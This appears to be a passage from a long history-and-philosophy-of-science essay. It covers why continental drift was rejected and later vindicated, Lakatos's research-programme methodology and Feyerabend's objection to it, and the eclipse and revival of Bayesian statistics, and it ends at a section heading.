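Wegener's attempts to measure drift directly made matters worse. He relied mainly on repeated readings of Greenland's longitude. In the last edition of his book he compared readings taken in western Greenland in 1922 and 1927, which differed by about 0.9 seconds of time. At that latitude this is about 180 metres, or 36 metres a year. Modern measurements show Greenland and Europe separating at about 2 centimetres a year, so his figure was roughly 1,800 times too high. Over five years the real movement would have changed the reading by about half a thousandth of a second, far too little for the observers to detect, so what he took for drift was almost entirely measurement error. The exaggerated speed also made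 the problem of the missing force harder, because pushing something through a stiff material quickly takes more force than pushing it slowly.

At the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism. He suggested that radioactive heat keeps the hot rock beneath the crust slowly circulating. The rock rises in some places, spreads sideways, carrying the continents with it, and sinks in others. Rock can behave as a solid when an earthquake wave passes through it and still flow over millions of years. Holmes's mechanism removed the objection that continents cannot plough through solid rock, because the rock beneath them moves too. But he had no direct evidence of such currents, and warned that a mechanism invented to fit the requirements had no scientific value until independent evidence supported it. Weber and Šešelja (2020), in *In Defence of Rationalist Accounts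 of the Continental Drift Debate*, consider his model fairly similar to the one that succeeded in the 1960s, but too tentative to justify accepting drift when he proposed it.

Stent's definition fits this case only in part. In a few simple steps, geologists could connect drift to isostasy and the fossil record, both of which they accepted, but not to the physics of the earth's interior, at least before Holmes.

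### Why American geologists were the most hostile

Geologists in the United States were especially hostile to drift. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes rejects the usual explanation, that Wegener lacked a mechanism. Scientists often accept that something happens before they know why, and geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on their cause.

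Oreskes instead explains the rejection by American standards of good scientific practice. As Pellegrini summarises her, American geologists tried to work out the earth's history from the physical evidence they observed, while Europeans were readier to reason from the laws of physics and chemistry. Americans also admired the method of "multiple working hypotheses", in which a researcher considers several explanations at once to avoid growing attached to one. Wegener's book argued for a single explanation throughout, so by that standard it looked like bad science. One critic quoted in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* said that he started with an idea and then searched selectively for evidence to support it.

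The third reason was technical. American surveyors had modeled isostasy by assuming that a region stands high because its rock is less dense, and that all regions balance at the same depth. The model had worked well for mapping the United States, but it was hard to reconcile with mountains formed by sideways squeezing, which thickens the crust without making it less dense.

Some Europeans were hostile too. The British geologist Philip Lake wrote in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". According to *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift*, German responses ranged from violent rejection by prominent scientists to active acceptance. Much of the steadiest support for drift came from the southern hemisphere, where the matching rocks were close at hand. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington funded some of the best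 work there, when the South African geologist Alexander du Toit compared the rocks of South America with those of his own country and found many more matches.

### Did drift deserve more work?

In *Rationality and irrationality in the history of continental drift* (2012), Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argued that scientists in the 1920s were right not to accept drift, but that the theory was worth pursuing even without believing it. They applied several criteria to what Wegener's contemporaries knew, so theirs is an evidence test. Fischer describes these criteria and the more general theory behind them, which Šešelja developed with Christian Straßer.

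The criterion of potential explanatory power concerns whether a theory explains things its rivals explain badly or not at all, and whether it handles the field's standard problems in a new way. Seselja (2025) calls such explanations "significant" in a set of lecture slides. Drift did well on this criterion because it explained the matching fossils without relying on sunken land bridges, which isostasy ruled out.

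Šešelja and Weber also consider inferential density, which is roughly how many conclusions follow from how few assumptions. Within the theory, the single claim that the continents had moved accounted for fossils, coastlines and mountain belts that would otherwise have needed separate explanations. The theory was also connected to neighbouring fields, including physics and seismology.

Drift did worst on consistency. The forces proposed to move the continents conflicted with accepted physics, and the idea that continents ploughed through the sea floor was hard to reconcile with the floor's strength. Šešelja and her co-authors treat consistency as a matter of degree, so a new theory can be worth pursuing despite conflicts if it explains enough. The rival theories had conflicts too, with isostasy and with radioactive heat. *The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift* uses a different theory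 of coherence and reaches a compatible conclusion, that Wegener's hypotheses supported one another well from his own point of view but, from his opponents', conflicted with much that was generally known.

Šešelja and Straßer's remaining criterion is programmatic character, meaning that researchers have a way to continue despite a theory's problems and to work towards solving them. Wegener estimated that the continental blocks were about 100 kilometres thick and the crust under the oceans no more than 5. On those figures, a continent would move mostly through a yielding layer beneath the crust, with only a thin sheet of rigid rock in its way. The estimates did not solve the problem of the force, but they gave researchers a next step, which was to study how that layer behaves.

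Fischer doubts that programmatic character belongs with the other criteria, which come from a theory of what justifies belief. A plan for further work is not evidence that a theory is true. Programmatic character may also conflict with inferential density, since a tightly connected set of claims leaves less room for adjustment. But neither objection seems to matter much when choosing what to work on, because a theory that gives researchers nothing to do is hard to pursue, however promising it looks.

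The criteria leave a lot to judgement. Šešelja and Weber don't weight them, so a geologist who cared most about consistency with physics could use them to reach the opposite verdict on drift. The two also chose the case knowing that drift was later vindicated. A harder test would apply the criteria to several speculative theories of the 1920s, including ones that failed, and see whether they separate the promising from the hopeless. Still, Šešelja and Weber's conclusion about drift seems right to me, because comparing fossils and rocks required few resources, the rival theories had serious problems, and drift would transform geology if it was true. It was reasonable not to accept drift as established, but premature to stop working on it.

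### What changed between the 1950s and 1968

The first new evidence came from magnetism in rocks. When lava cools, its iron minerals keep the direction of the earth's magnetic field at that moment. The field is roughly horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, and in between its dip depends on latitude:

tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude).

A lava with a dip of 49 degrees therefore formed about 30 degrees from the equator. In the 1950s British researchers used such measurements to show that lavas in western India, now about 20 degrees north, had formed far south of the equator. They also plotted where the magnetic pole seemed to have been at different times. Rocks from Europe and from North America gave separate tracks, which roughly coincided if the Atlantic was closed. Sceptics replied that old rocks might not have kept their magnetism reliably.

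The American geologist Harry Hess proposed a new mechanism for drift in a 1960 report, published in 1962. Hot rock rises at mid-ocean ridges and forms new sea floor, which moves away on both sides and eventually sinks back into the earth at deep trenches. Robert Dietz named this process sea-floor spreading in 1961. In this account, continents did not have to plough through the sea floor, because they moved with it.

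In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, worked out how to test seafloor spreading. The earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and new seafloor should record the field's direction as it forms, leaving stripes of alternating magnetism parallel to the ridge. The stripes on one side should mirror those on the other, and their distance from the ridge should equal the speed of spreading multiplied by their age. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago, so if the floor moves 2 centimetres a year on each side, the boundary from that reversal should be about 16 kilometres from the ridge on both sides. The Canadian geologist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but journals rejected his paper.

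By 1966 ships had recorded a symmetrical magnetic pattern across a ridge in the South Pacific, and it matched the dates of reversals measured in lavas on land. Earthquake records then confirmed J. Tuzo Wilson's prediction about which way the sea floor slips along the fractures that cut across ridges. In 1967 and 1968 several researchers combined these results into plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's outer shell consists of large rigid plates that move relative to one another.

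More work on drift in the 1930s could not have produced most of this evidence. It depended on sensitive magnetometers, ocean surveys and a worldwide network of seismographs, many of them products of the Second World War and the Cold War. Still, a few more researchers might have tested Holmes's mechanism and extended du Toit's comparisons, and more geologists would have known what to look for when the instruments arrived.

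### Which of Wegener's claims survived

Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, call plate tectonics "quite different" from Wegener's original theory. Drift was therefore only partly vindicated, with some of its original claims kept and others discarded.

| Wegener's claim | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The continents once formed a single landmass | Kept |
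| Continents move apart and sometimes collide | Kept |
| Sunken land bridges do not explain the matching fossils | Kept |
| Continents plough through the ocean floor | Discarded: plates carry continents and sea floor together |
| Pole-flight and tidal forces move them | Discarded: the main forces come from heat inside the earth and the weight of sinking plates |
| Greenland moves tens of metres a year | Discarded: the rate is about 2 centimetres |

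Wegener was partly right about when Pangaea broke up. Weber and Šešelja credit him with correctly placing the break-up in the Cretaceous, which began about 145 million years ago. The European Geosciences Union dates it to about 200 million years ago, although the South Atlantic did open in the Cretaceous.

### Evidence or styles of thought?

Pellegrini argues that evidence alone does not explain the outcome. In his 2019 article he describes two "styles of thought", habits of reasoning that determine which theories a group will accept. Fixists see the earth as essentially stable, and mobilists see it as always changing. Both styles are centuries old and extend beyond geology, with creationism on the fixist side and evolution on the mobilist side. On his account, drift won because mobilists gained university posts and taught the next generation.

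Several facts support his view. At a Royal Society symposium in 1964, prominent scientists still rejected drift despite the new evidence. In 1972 Paul Wesson published a list of 74 objections to drift and plate tectonics. Studies that Pellegrini cites found that mainly young scientists accepted drift in the late 1960s, and that scientists with more publications were less likely to accept it. Only a couple of authors seemed to change their minds in print.

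Weber and Šešelja replied in 2020 that Pellegrini had criticised only a crude form of rationalism, in which a theory wins when enough data accumulates. They prefer a version based on Laudan's idea that theories compete to solve problems, including conceptual ones. They argue that geologists rejected Wegener's theory mainly because of severe theoretical objections, and that Hess's theory, which geologists accepted in the 1960s, did not face those objections. They add that a community can contain biased people and still make its main decisions for scientific reasons.

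Pellegrini (2022) answers in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* that both versions have the same fault. In each, a philosopher compares two theories, finds one better and assumes that scientists chose it for that reason, without checking what they thought. Pellegrini also finds the argument circular, because sorting Wegener's claims into correct and incorrect relies on today's consensus, which is what needs explaining. He says he claimed only that rationalist accounts leave out the social side of acceptance, not that they fail.

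Pellegrini's demand for evidence about real geologists is fair, but the evidence he relies on most, a 1978 survey of American geologists, is shaky. The survey found that 22 per cent accepted drift before 1961 and about 87 per cent by 1977. In 2019 he wrote that recent converts and fierce opponents were equally unaware of the new literature, but in 2022 he wrote that they were equally well versed in it. The wording he quotes from the survey is only that acceptance was relatively independent of familiarity with the literature. He also reports that the geologists who knew the modern evidence best had accepted the theory before 1970, as one would expect if the evidence mattered.

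New appointments alone also can't easily explain the speed of the change. If geologists work for about 40 years, about 40 per cent of them would be replaced in 16 years. Even if all those who retired were opponents and all the newcomers supporters, acceptance would have risen from 22 per cent to only 62. Unless the profession was growing very fast, the rest of the increase must have come from geologists who changed their minds. Many of them had probably never published on drift, so a study of publications would miss them.

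Styles of thought also do little to explain the timing. Mobilism had prevailed in biology decades before Wegener gave his lecture, yet most geologists rejected drift for another half-century and then accepted it within a few years of the evidence from magnetic stripes. Pellegrini's account better explains the people who still rejected drift after that. Jeffreys, who had shown in the 1920s that Wegener's forces were too weak, was still arguing in 1970 that the physical properties of the earth ruled out drift.

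## Progress and degeneration: can Lakatos's method say when to stop?

The criteria that Šešelja and Weber applied to continental drift assess how promising a theory looks at a single moment. The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to judge a line of research by its record over many years. His standards separate research that keeps finding new things from research that only explains away its failures. His friend and fellow philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that these standards include no rule for when to give up an idea.

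### How a programme survives its failures

Lakatos tried to improve on Popper's demand that scientists give up a theory once a test has refuted it. Scientists have often ignored this rule and been right. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, because it was too small for earlier instruments. By then astronomers had long accepted that the earth moves.

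Lakatos therefore appraised research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of claims, which its adherents protect from refutation. In Newton's programme, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict where a planet will appear in the sky, astronomers also need assumptions about the masses and positions of the sun and planets, and about how the atmosphere bends light. Lakatos called these assumptions the protective belt.

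When a prediction fails, logic establishes only that something in the combination is wrong:

- If the hard core and the protective belt are both true, the planet will be at a certain point tonight.
- The planet is not there.
- Therefore some claim in the hard core or the protective belt is false.

The programme's rule for this situation, the negative heuristic, is to keep the hard core and change the belt. Lakatos (1969), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, illustrates it with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. Newton's followers never question the law of gravitation. They suppose instead that an unknown smaller planet is pulling the planet off course, and build a bigger telescope to look for it. When they find nothing, they suppose that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the smaller planet, and send up a satellite to detect the cloud.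 If the satellite finds no cloud, they question its instruments.

Real astronomers have done the same. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was causing irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had calculated. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers searched for it for decades without finding it. In 1915 Einstein's theory of gravitation accounted for Mercury's orbit with no extra planet. Le Verrier followed the same rule both times and could not have known from it which search would succeed.

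A programme also needs a plan for what to work on next, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. Newton began with a point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law ruled this out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets and replaced the points with solid balls. By Lakatos's account, the mathematics of solid balls was so difficult that it delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. After that, Newton let the balls spin and the planets pull on one another. He knew the early models were false, but he could ignore the observations that contradicted them because he knew roughly what models would replace them.

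The history doesn't fit this scheme neatly. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, accepts Alan Musgrave's objection that not every Newtonian treated the hard core as untouchable. Some proposed changing the mathematical form of the law of gravitation to deal with observations that didn't fit it. Lakatos also admitted that historians can identify a hard core only with hindsight. This makes the method harder to use on a current programme, whose members may not yet know which claims they would refuse to give up.

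### What counts as progress

Scientists can always defend a programme by adjusting its protective belt, so Lakatos asked what the adjustments achieve. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new theory in the series predicts something that its predecessor did not. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions turn out to be true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. The confirmations need not come at every step, because Lakatos wanted to leave scientists some room to persist with a programme stubbornly.

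Suppose a man bets on horses by a system and explains a loss by saying the ground was wet. If he then correctly predicts which horses will lose the next time it rains, he has learned something from the excuse. If he only gives his reasons after the race, his system is degenerating, however plausible they sound. Lakatos thought Marxists had behaved like this. They had predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, they explained each failure afterwards, without predicting anything new that came true.

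Lakatos's favourite example of progress was Halley's comet. He wrote in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978) that when Newton published his theory, most people took comets for warnings from an angry God, while a little-known theory of Kepler's held that they travelled in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets move in ellipses and must come back. Edmond Halley, working within Newton's programme, concluded that the comet of 1682 was one of them. It returned 76 years later, at the end of 1758. Halley had given only an approximate date, and Alexis Clairaut's improved forecast, which included the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, was still about a month out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Lakatos, wrongly says the comet returned after 72 years, exactly where and when Halley had predicted. Halley's prediction was still an impressive success,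 because no rival theory gave anyone a reason to expect that comet.

Lakatos at first counted a prediction as new only if nobody already knew the fact and no rival theory predicted it. By that standard, Einstein's theory would have earned no credit for explaining Mercury's irregular orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. Lakatos later accepted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar, which also gives credit for a known fact if the programme's hard core was not designed to explain it. The amendment is sensible, but it means the verdict on a programme can depend on which definition of novelty the judge prefers.

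### Programmes that make no predictions

Programmes in philosophy and mathematics do not predict events such as the return of a comet, so Lakatos needed another test for them. He developed it while criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to define how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. By this test, a programme degenerates when its members turn to problems less interesting than the one they started with. In the extreme case, they solve only problems they created. Lakatos did not object to every change of problem, since the new problem may be more important than the old one.

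Carnap's methods worked well for simple cases such as drawing coloured balls from an urn. Suppose that every ball is either red or black, and that s of the n balls drawn so far were red. An old rule, which Carnap's system includes as a special case, gives the probability that the next ball will be red as

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten red balls in ten draws, this comes to 11/12, or about 92 per cent. A scientific law, however, covers an unlimited number of cases. Applying the rule again and again gives the probability that the next m balls will all be red:

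11 / (11 + m).

The probability of drawing only red balls is one half for 11 more draws and about 1 per cent for 1,000 more, and it approaches zero as the number of draws grows. If the supply of balls is endless, the law that they are all red has a probability of zero, however many red balls have come up. Carnap fell back on estimating the probability of the next case instead of the law. This let him answer ever more refined questions about urns, but it did not measure the support for theories such as Newton's, which he had set out to do.

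Lakatos accepted that Popper's attempts to refute Carnap had failed and that Carnap had made no comparable mistakes. He still judged Carnap's programme to be degenerating, because it had drifted so far from its original purpose. The verdict seems fair, but the test depends on someone's opinion of which problems are interesting and on when it is applied. A mathematician may spend years on sub-problems of her own making before she solves the last one and the theorem follows, and until then her work looks much like Carnap's. Anyone appraising the more mathematical alignment agendas would face the same difficulty.

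### Feyerabend's objection

Feyerabend asked what scientists are supposed to do once they know that their programme is degenerating. He developed his objection from the late 1960s and published its best-known version in *Against Method* (1975). It runs as follows:

1. A degenerating programme can recover, and some of the best science has come from programmes that did.
2. Lakatos sets no time limit after which scientists must abandon a degenerating programme.
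3. So a scientist who stays with a degenerating programme never breaks a rule, because it may be about to recover.
4. Standards that never require anyone to stop have no practical force.

Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's method was hardly distinguishable from his own slogan, "anything goes".

Lakatos could not simply add a time limit, because a declining programme might recover the year after any limit expired. He had argued against Popper that scientists should not throw out a faulty theory at once, because it may improve. In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini reconstructs the dispute between Lakatos and Feyerabend as an invented dialogue, with footnotes to their published work. In it, Feyerabend uses the same argument against Lakatos, saying that a declining programme also deserves patience because it may recover.

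Few people dispute that abandoned ideas sometimes recover. Feyerabend pointed to the idea that the earth moves, which was discredited from the time of Aristotle and Ptolemy until Copernicus took it up. Lakatos thought there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights, although chemists struggled with it for about a century.

In Motterlini's dialogue, the Lakatos character claims that nobody in the history of physics who stuck to a highly degenerating programme, when a progressive alternative was available, has ever made it progressive again. Old ideas such as atomism did come back, but as parts of new programmes. If true, this would weaken the objection considerably, but whether it is true depends on where one programme ends and the next begins. Continental drift supports the claim if Hess started a new programme in 1960, and counts against it if he revived Wegener's.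 Historians can identify a programme's hard core only with hindsight, so either reading is possible.

### Appraisal without advice

Lakatos's main reply was that he appraised programmes and did not advise scientists. Similarly, a football league table records which teams have been winning without requiring anyone to change their allegiance. Augustin Fresnel's work on the wave theory of light shows why appraisal and advice should be kept apart. When he began in the early nineteenth century, it was not clearly the best theory available. His work made it the best, and he would never have done that work under a rule that everyone must join the leading programme.

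Lakatos held that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided that they publicly admit its poor record. In his view, taking the risk is rational as long as they do not pretend it is not there. Feyerabend replied that, by this reasoning, the police should praise a thief as an honest man so long as he admits to stealing. The comparison is unfair, because theft harms other people, while work on an unpromising idea mostly uses up the scientist's own time. The condition also has some practical use, though it does not require anyone to stop. A student choosing a supervisor, for example, is better off knowing that the supervisor's programme has gone twenty years without a confirmed prediction.

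Lakatos wrote that editors should refuse to publish papers from people who cling to a degenerating programme, since such papers mostly restate old positions or patch them up, and that research foundations should refuse to fund them. This is a rule about stopping, but it is addressed to editors and funders instead of scientists. Most experimental work ends when funding is refused. A theorist with a salary might carry on regardless, but Rosenblatt could not have built a roomful of equipment at Cornell without a sponsor.

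Feyerabend accused Lakatos of wanting it both ways, and the charge seems justified. Leaving the decision to funders does not settle when they should make it. Funders who withdraw as soon as a programme begins to degenerate will close some that would have recovered, which is the mistake Lakatos found in Popper. Funders who wait need the time limit that Lakatos declined to set. When Paul Werbos asked for money in the early 1980s to try his training method on neural networks, an official following Lakatos's advice would have seen some fifteen years in which almost nobody had got multilayer networks to do anything useful, and would have had good reason to turn Werbos down.

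Lakatos also offered a limit that depends on rivals instead of years. The reason to reject a programme is that a rival explains its successes and goes on to discover more. This is his most useful answer, because scientists can check it without guessing about the future. But Lakatos wrote that a defeated programme can still come back if a new version predicts more than the last one and some of what it adds is confirmed. He allowed that its defenders might hold out for a long time before producing one.

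### Musgrave's repair

Musgrave (1976), in *Method or Madness?*, tried to rescue the method by addressing its advice to the scientific community as a whole and leaving individual scientists free to choose. His teacher Lakatos and Lakatos's colleague John Worrall had denied that a methodology gives advice at all, according to *Musgrave's “Appraisals and Advice”*, an article that examines Musgrave's argument that it does.

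A scientific community can go wrong even when none of its members has. This leaves a gap in Feyerabend's argument that if no single scientist does wrong by staying with a degenerating programme, Lakatos's method cannot criticise anybody. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, one progressive programme and one degenerating programme. With five people on the degenerating one, the field loses little if they are mistaken. With 95 people on it, the field is wasting most of its talent, although each of them could give the same reasons as the five. In Motterlini's dialogue, the Lakatos character similarly says that the community should give most of its money and effort to the better programme, but stresses that it should not give all. A funder who followed this advice would cut a degenerating programme's grants without ending them.

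The repair assumes that past progress is a sign of future progress. Lakatos knew he needed an assumption of this kind, and had urged Popper to accept a "whiff of 'inductivism'", a principle that links success by the rules of science to getting nearer the truth. Without such a principle, a community has no more reason to back a programme that has been progressing than one that has not. The assumption is plausible, but Lakatos could offer it only as a conjecture. To find out how reliable it is, someone would have to tally the outcomes of past programmes.

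"Most" is also vague, because it does not settle whether a degenerating programme should keep 30 per cent of a field's researchers or 1 per cent, or whether its share should ever fall to zero. Musgrave does not seem to regard the matter as closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote mentions his repair in a single sentence and describes Feyerabend's challenge as still open.

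### A verdict that lasted thirteen years

In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement and active help, applied the method to an ongoing dispute about why average IQ scores differ between groups of people. The environmentalist programme explains the differences by the conditions in which people live, and the hereditarian programme by inheritance. Urbach concluded that the environmentalist programme was degenerating compared with its rival.

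In 1987 James Flynn published data from 14 countries in which average IQ scores had risen by between 5 and 25 points in a single generation. These are large gains, since the tests are usually scaled so that about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones. A population's genes cannot change that much so quickly, so something in the environment had produced the differences between these groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's method, and judges that Flynn's discovery put the environmentalist programme, which Urbach had judged to be degenerating, into the lead.

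That judgement is a little too quick. Flynn's data prove that the environment can cause large differences in average scores, but they do not by themselves show what caused a particular difference between two groups living at the same time. It is also unclear whether environmentalists had predicted the rise. Lakatos's original definition would give them credit only if they had, but under Zahar's amendment it may be enough that they had not designed their programme to explain it. Still, it was now the hereditarians who had to explain a large anomaly after the event.

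A defender of Lakatos could reply that Urbach described the record correctly as it stood in 1974, and that the record then changed. This defence is fair if the method is only for appraisal, but much weaker if editors and funders are meant to act on the appraisal. Flynn relied largely on test results that other people had already collected, so denying him funding might not have stopped him. But if editors had followed Lakatos's advice and rejected papers from the environmentalist side, the field might have lost the evidence that changed researchers' minds.

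### From a record to a forecast

Philosophers remember the IQ case because it was embarrassing, so it doesn't show how often later evidence reverses such verdicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 programmes have each gone ten years without a confirmed new prediction, and that four of them will recover in the next ten. All 100 are degenerating by Lakatos's criterion, which cannot pick out the four because their records look like the others' until they recover. A funder who closed all 100 would be right about 96 of them, while one who kept them all would pay for 96 failures. Which policy is better depends on what the work costs, what a recovery is worth and the actual recovery rate, which would have to come from a count of past programmes.

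An observer can sometimes learn more by asking why a research programme has a poor record than by counting its confirmed predictions. The neural network groups at Stanford and SRI had stalled on training hidden units, and supporters of continental drift in the 1930s lacked the instruments to survey the sea floor. A count of confirmed predictions leaves out these obstacles, but knowing them would have helped an observer judge what each idea needed to recover.

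## Vindication: the return of Bayesian statistics

Bayesian statistics also had to wait for an obstacle to be removed, because for most realistic problems nobody could carry out the calculations it required. In about 1990 statisticians found a way around these calculations, and the method spread quickly. It is less clear what this vindicated. Unlike the claim that continents move, a statistical method can't be true or false, because it is a procedure for drawing conclusions from data.

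Vindicating a method can mean three things. Its defenders may answer the objections that drove people away, it may solve problems that its rivals solve badly or not at all, or people may take it up. Any of these can happen without the others. Doctors used bloodletting for centuries although it mostly did harm, and astronomers relied on calculus for more than a hundred years before mathematicians answered the objections to its infinitely small quantities. Adoption is the easiest of the three to measure but the weakest evidence that a method is good.

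### Bayes' theorem

Thomas Bayes was an English minister whose essay on probability appeared in 1763, after his death. According to Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?*, he solved only a special case, and the general theorem came later, from the French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace. For a hypothesis H and some data D, it is

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior probability, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. P(D | H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(D) is the probability of the data over all the hypotheses. The result, P(H | D), is the posterior probability of the hypothesis.

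Suppose that either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote an unsigned essay containing a certain word, which occurs in 60 per cent of Hamilton's essays and 20 per cent of Madison's (the numbers are invented). A historian with no leaning either way gives each man a prior of 0.5. Multiplying each prior by the word's frequency gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for Hamilton and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Madison, so the posterior probability that Hamilton wrote the essay is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. A historian who started by giving Hamilton only 20 per cent gets 0.12/(0.12 + 0.16), or about 43 per cent, from the same word.

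Statisticians have argued about where the prior should come from and whether a hypothesis can have a probability at all. They agree on Bayes' theorem itself, which follows from the definition of conditional probability.

### Why Fisher and Neyman rejected priors

This reasoning used to be called inverse probability because it runs backwards from effects to causes. Its users often chose a flat prior, which treats every possible value of an unknown quantity as equally probable. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician at an agricultural research station, learned the method as a student and turned against it. Fisher (1922) complained of a paradox in it that "like an impenetrable jungle arrests progress". In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, a manual meant especially for biologists, Fisher (1925) wrote that the theory of inverse probability "is founded upon an error, and must be wholly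 ...".

Fisher (1930) explained in *Inverse Probability* that a flat prior is arbitrary because it depends on how a quantity is expressed, just as the times of men running 100 yards are distributed differently from their speeds. Suppose you know only that a runner takes between 10 and 20 seconds. If every time is equally probable, there is a 50 per cent chance that he takes less than 15 seconds. But knowing this range of times is the same as knowing that his speed is between 5 and 10 yards a second. If every speed is equally probable, there is a 67 per cent chance that he runs faster than 6.67 yards a second and so takes less than 15 seconds.

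Fisher allowed one exception, which he called trivial. If the population under study is a random draw from a larger "super-population" whose make-up is accurately known, the prior is an ordinary frequency and Bayes' theorem applies. For example, a factory with records of thousands of past batches could use the share that turned out faulty as the prior probability that a new batch is faulty.

Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, objected for a related reason. He understood probability as a frequency over many repetitions. A coin's chance of landing heads is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it, so on this view it makes no sense to say that the number is probably above a half. Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) instead proposed the confidence interval, a range calculated from the data by a fixed rule. Over many samples, 95 per cent of the ranges the rule produces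 contain the true value, but this does not mean that any single range has a 95 per cent probability of containing it. Fisher and Neyman quarrelled bitterly over much else, but some mixture of their methods, now called frequentist, displaced inverse probability. Lehmann's *Jerzy Neyman* (1994) reports that Neyman's approach dominated theoretical statistics in the following decades.

George Boole, John Venn and George Chrystal had already made the complaint about flat priors in the nineteenth century, and Fisher credited them with the method's decline. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, checked the writings of the period and found that inverse methods stayed respectable until the 1920s, when Fisher and then Neyman eclipsed them. In 1930 Fisher himself gave the best explanation for the delay: the critics had offered nothing to replace the method. Scientists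 had data to analyse, so they kept using a method with a known flaw until they had an alternative.

### What survived

Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist who had shown that Wegener's forces were too weak to move continents, was also the most determined defender of inverse probability. He argued with Fisher in print in the early 1930s and published *Theory of Probability* in 1939. His answer to the problem of the runner was a prior that gives the same result however one expresses the quantity. For a positive quantity such as a time, this prior is proportional to 1 divided by the quantity. The chance that the runner takes less than 15 seconds is then about 58 per cent, whether one starts from times or from speeds. (Ernest Lhoste had published much the same idea in a French artillery journal in 1923.) The answer is consistent, but it is harder to say why anyone should believe it. Jeffreys also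 had few listeners. Dennis Lindley, who attended his Cambridge lectures after the war, remembered an audience of about six.

During the Second World War Alan Turing used Bayesian reasoning to break codes at Bletchley Park. He worked with odds, for which the theorem takes a simpler form:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In the essay's example it is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so even odds become 3 to 1. Turing took logarithms of these factors so that he could add up evidence as it arrived. His assistant I. J. Good asked him whether this was essentially Bayes' theorem, and Turing answered, "I suppose so." Good described the reasoning in a book he had largely finished by 1947, but the codebreaking stayed secret until the 1970s.

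Insurers had their own version of Bayesian statistics. They set a client's premium by blending the client's record with the average for similar clients, and gave the record more weight the longer it was. In 1950 the actuary Arthur Bailey connected this practice, called credibility theory, with Laplace's form of Bayes' rule, with the average for similar clients as the prior. Fisher's objection hardly applies to this use, because an insurer with thousands of similar clients on file comes close to knowing the super-population he required.

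In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage gave Bayesian statistics a new foundation. He proved that a person whose choices obey certain rules of consistency must act as if they assign probabilities to uncertain events and maximise expected benefit. On this account, a prior is a person's opinion, and two reasonable people may start from different ones, but their disagreement shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the disputed essay contained five independent clues, each with a Bayes factor of 3, the combined factor would be 243, and the two historians who began at 50 and 20 per cent would end at 99.6 and 98.4 per cent. Savage and Lindley both took years to become full Bayesians. In his 1965 textbook, Lindley still looked for Bayesian solutions that resembled frequentist ones, but by then he was building a group of Bayesian statisticians in Wales. He later built a larger one in London.

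In the summer of 1959, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace began work on a dispute over who wrote some of the *Federalist* papers, which urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. Hamilton and Madison had written most of the papers, but historians could not agree who had written a small number of them. Mosteller and Wallace calculated posterior odds for each disputed paper, and the odds strongly favoured Madison. Fienberg calls this the first serious large-scale Bayesian investigation to make heavy use of computers.

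On American election nights starting in 1962, John Tukey's team at NBC forecast the results by combining early returns with priors drawn from past elections. Tukey refused to let his colleagues publish the method, saying it was "too soon" and that it belonged to NBC's parent company.

"Abandoned" seems a fair description of Bayesian methods in mathematical statistics between about 1930 and 1950. In 1953 George Barnard, who had used similar ideas in wartime work on inspection, wrote of Bayes' theorem and "the obscurity into which it had been driven in recent years". Zabell likewise puts the eclipse at about a quarter of a century. From the mid-1950s a growing minority worked on Bayesian methods, so the methods were out of favour but no longer abandoned. Publications also understated their use, because two of the most impressive applications were secret.

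The abandonment was premature in one respect, because Fisher had given good reasons to distrust flat priors but not to stop studying priors based on records, which he had himself allowed as an exception. Karl Pearson, the leading English statistician of the previous generation, had already argued for basing priors on past experience.

### The cost of the calculation

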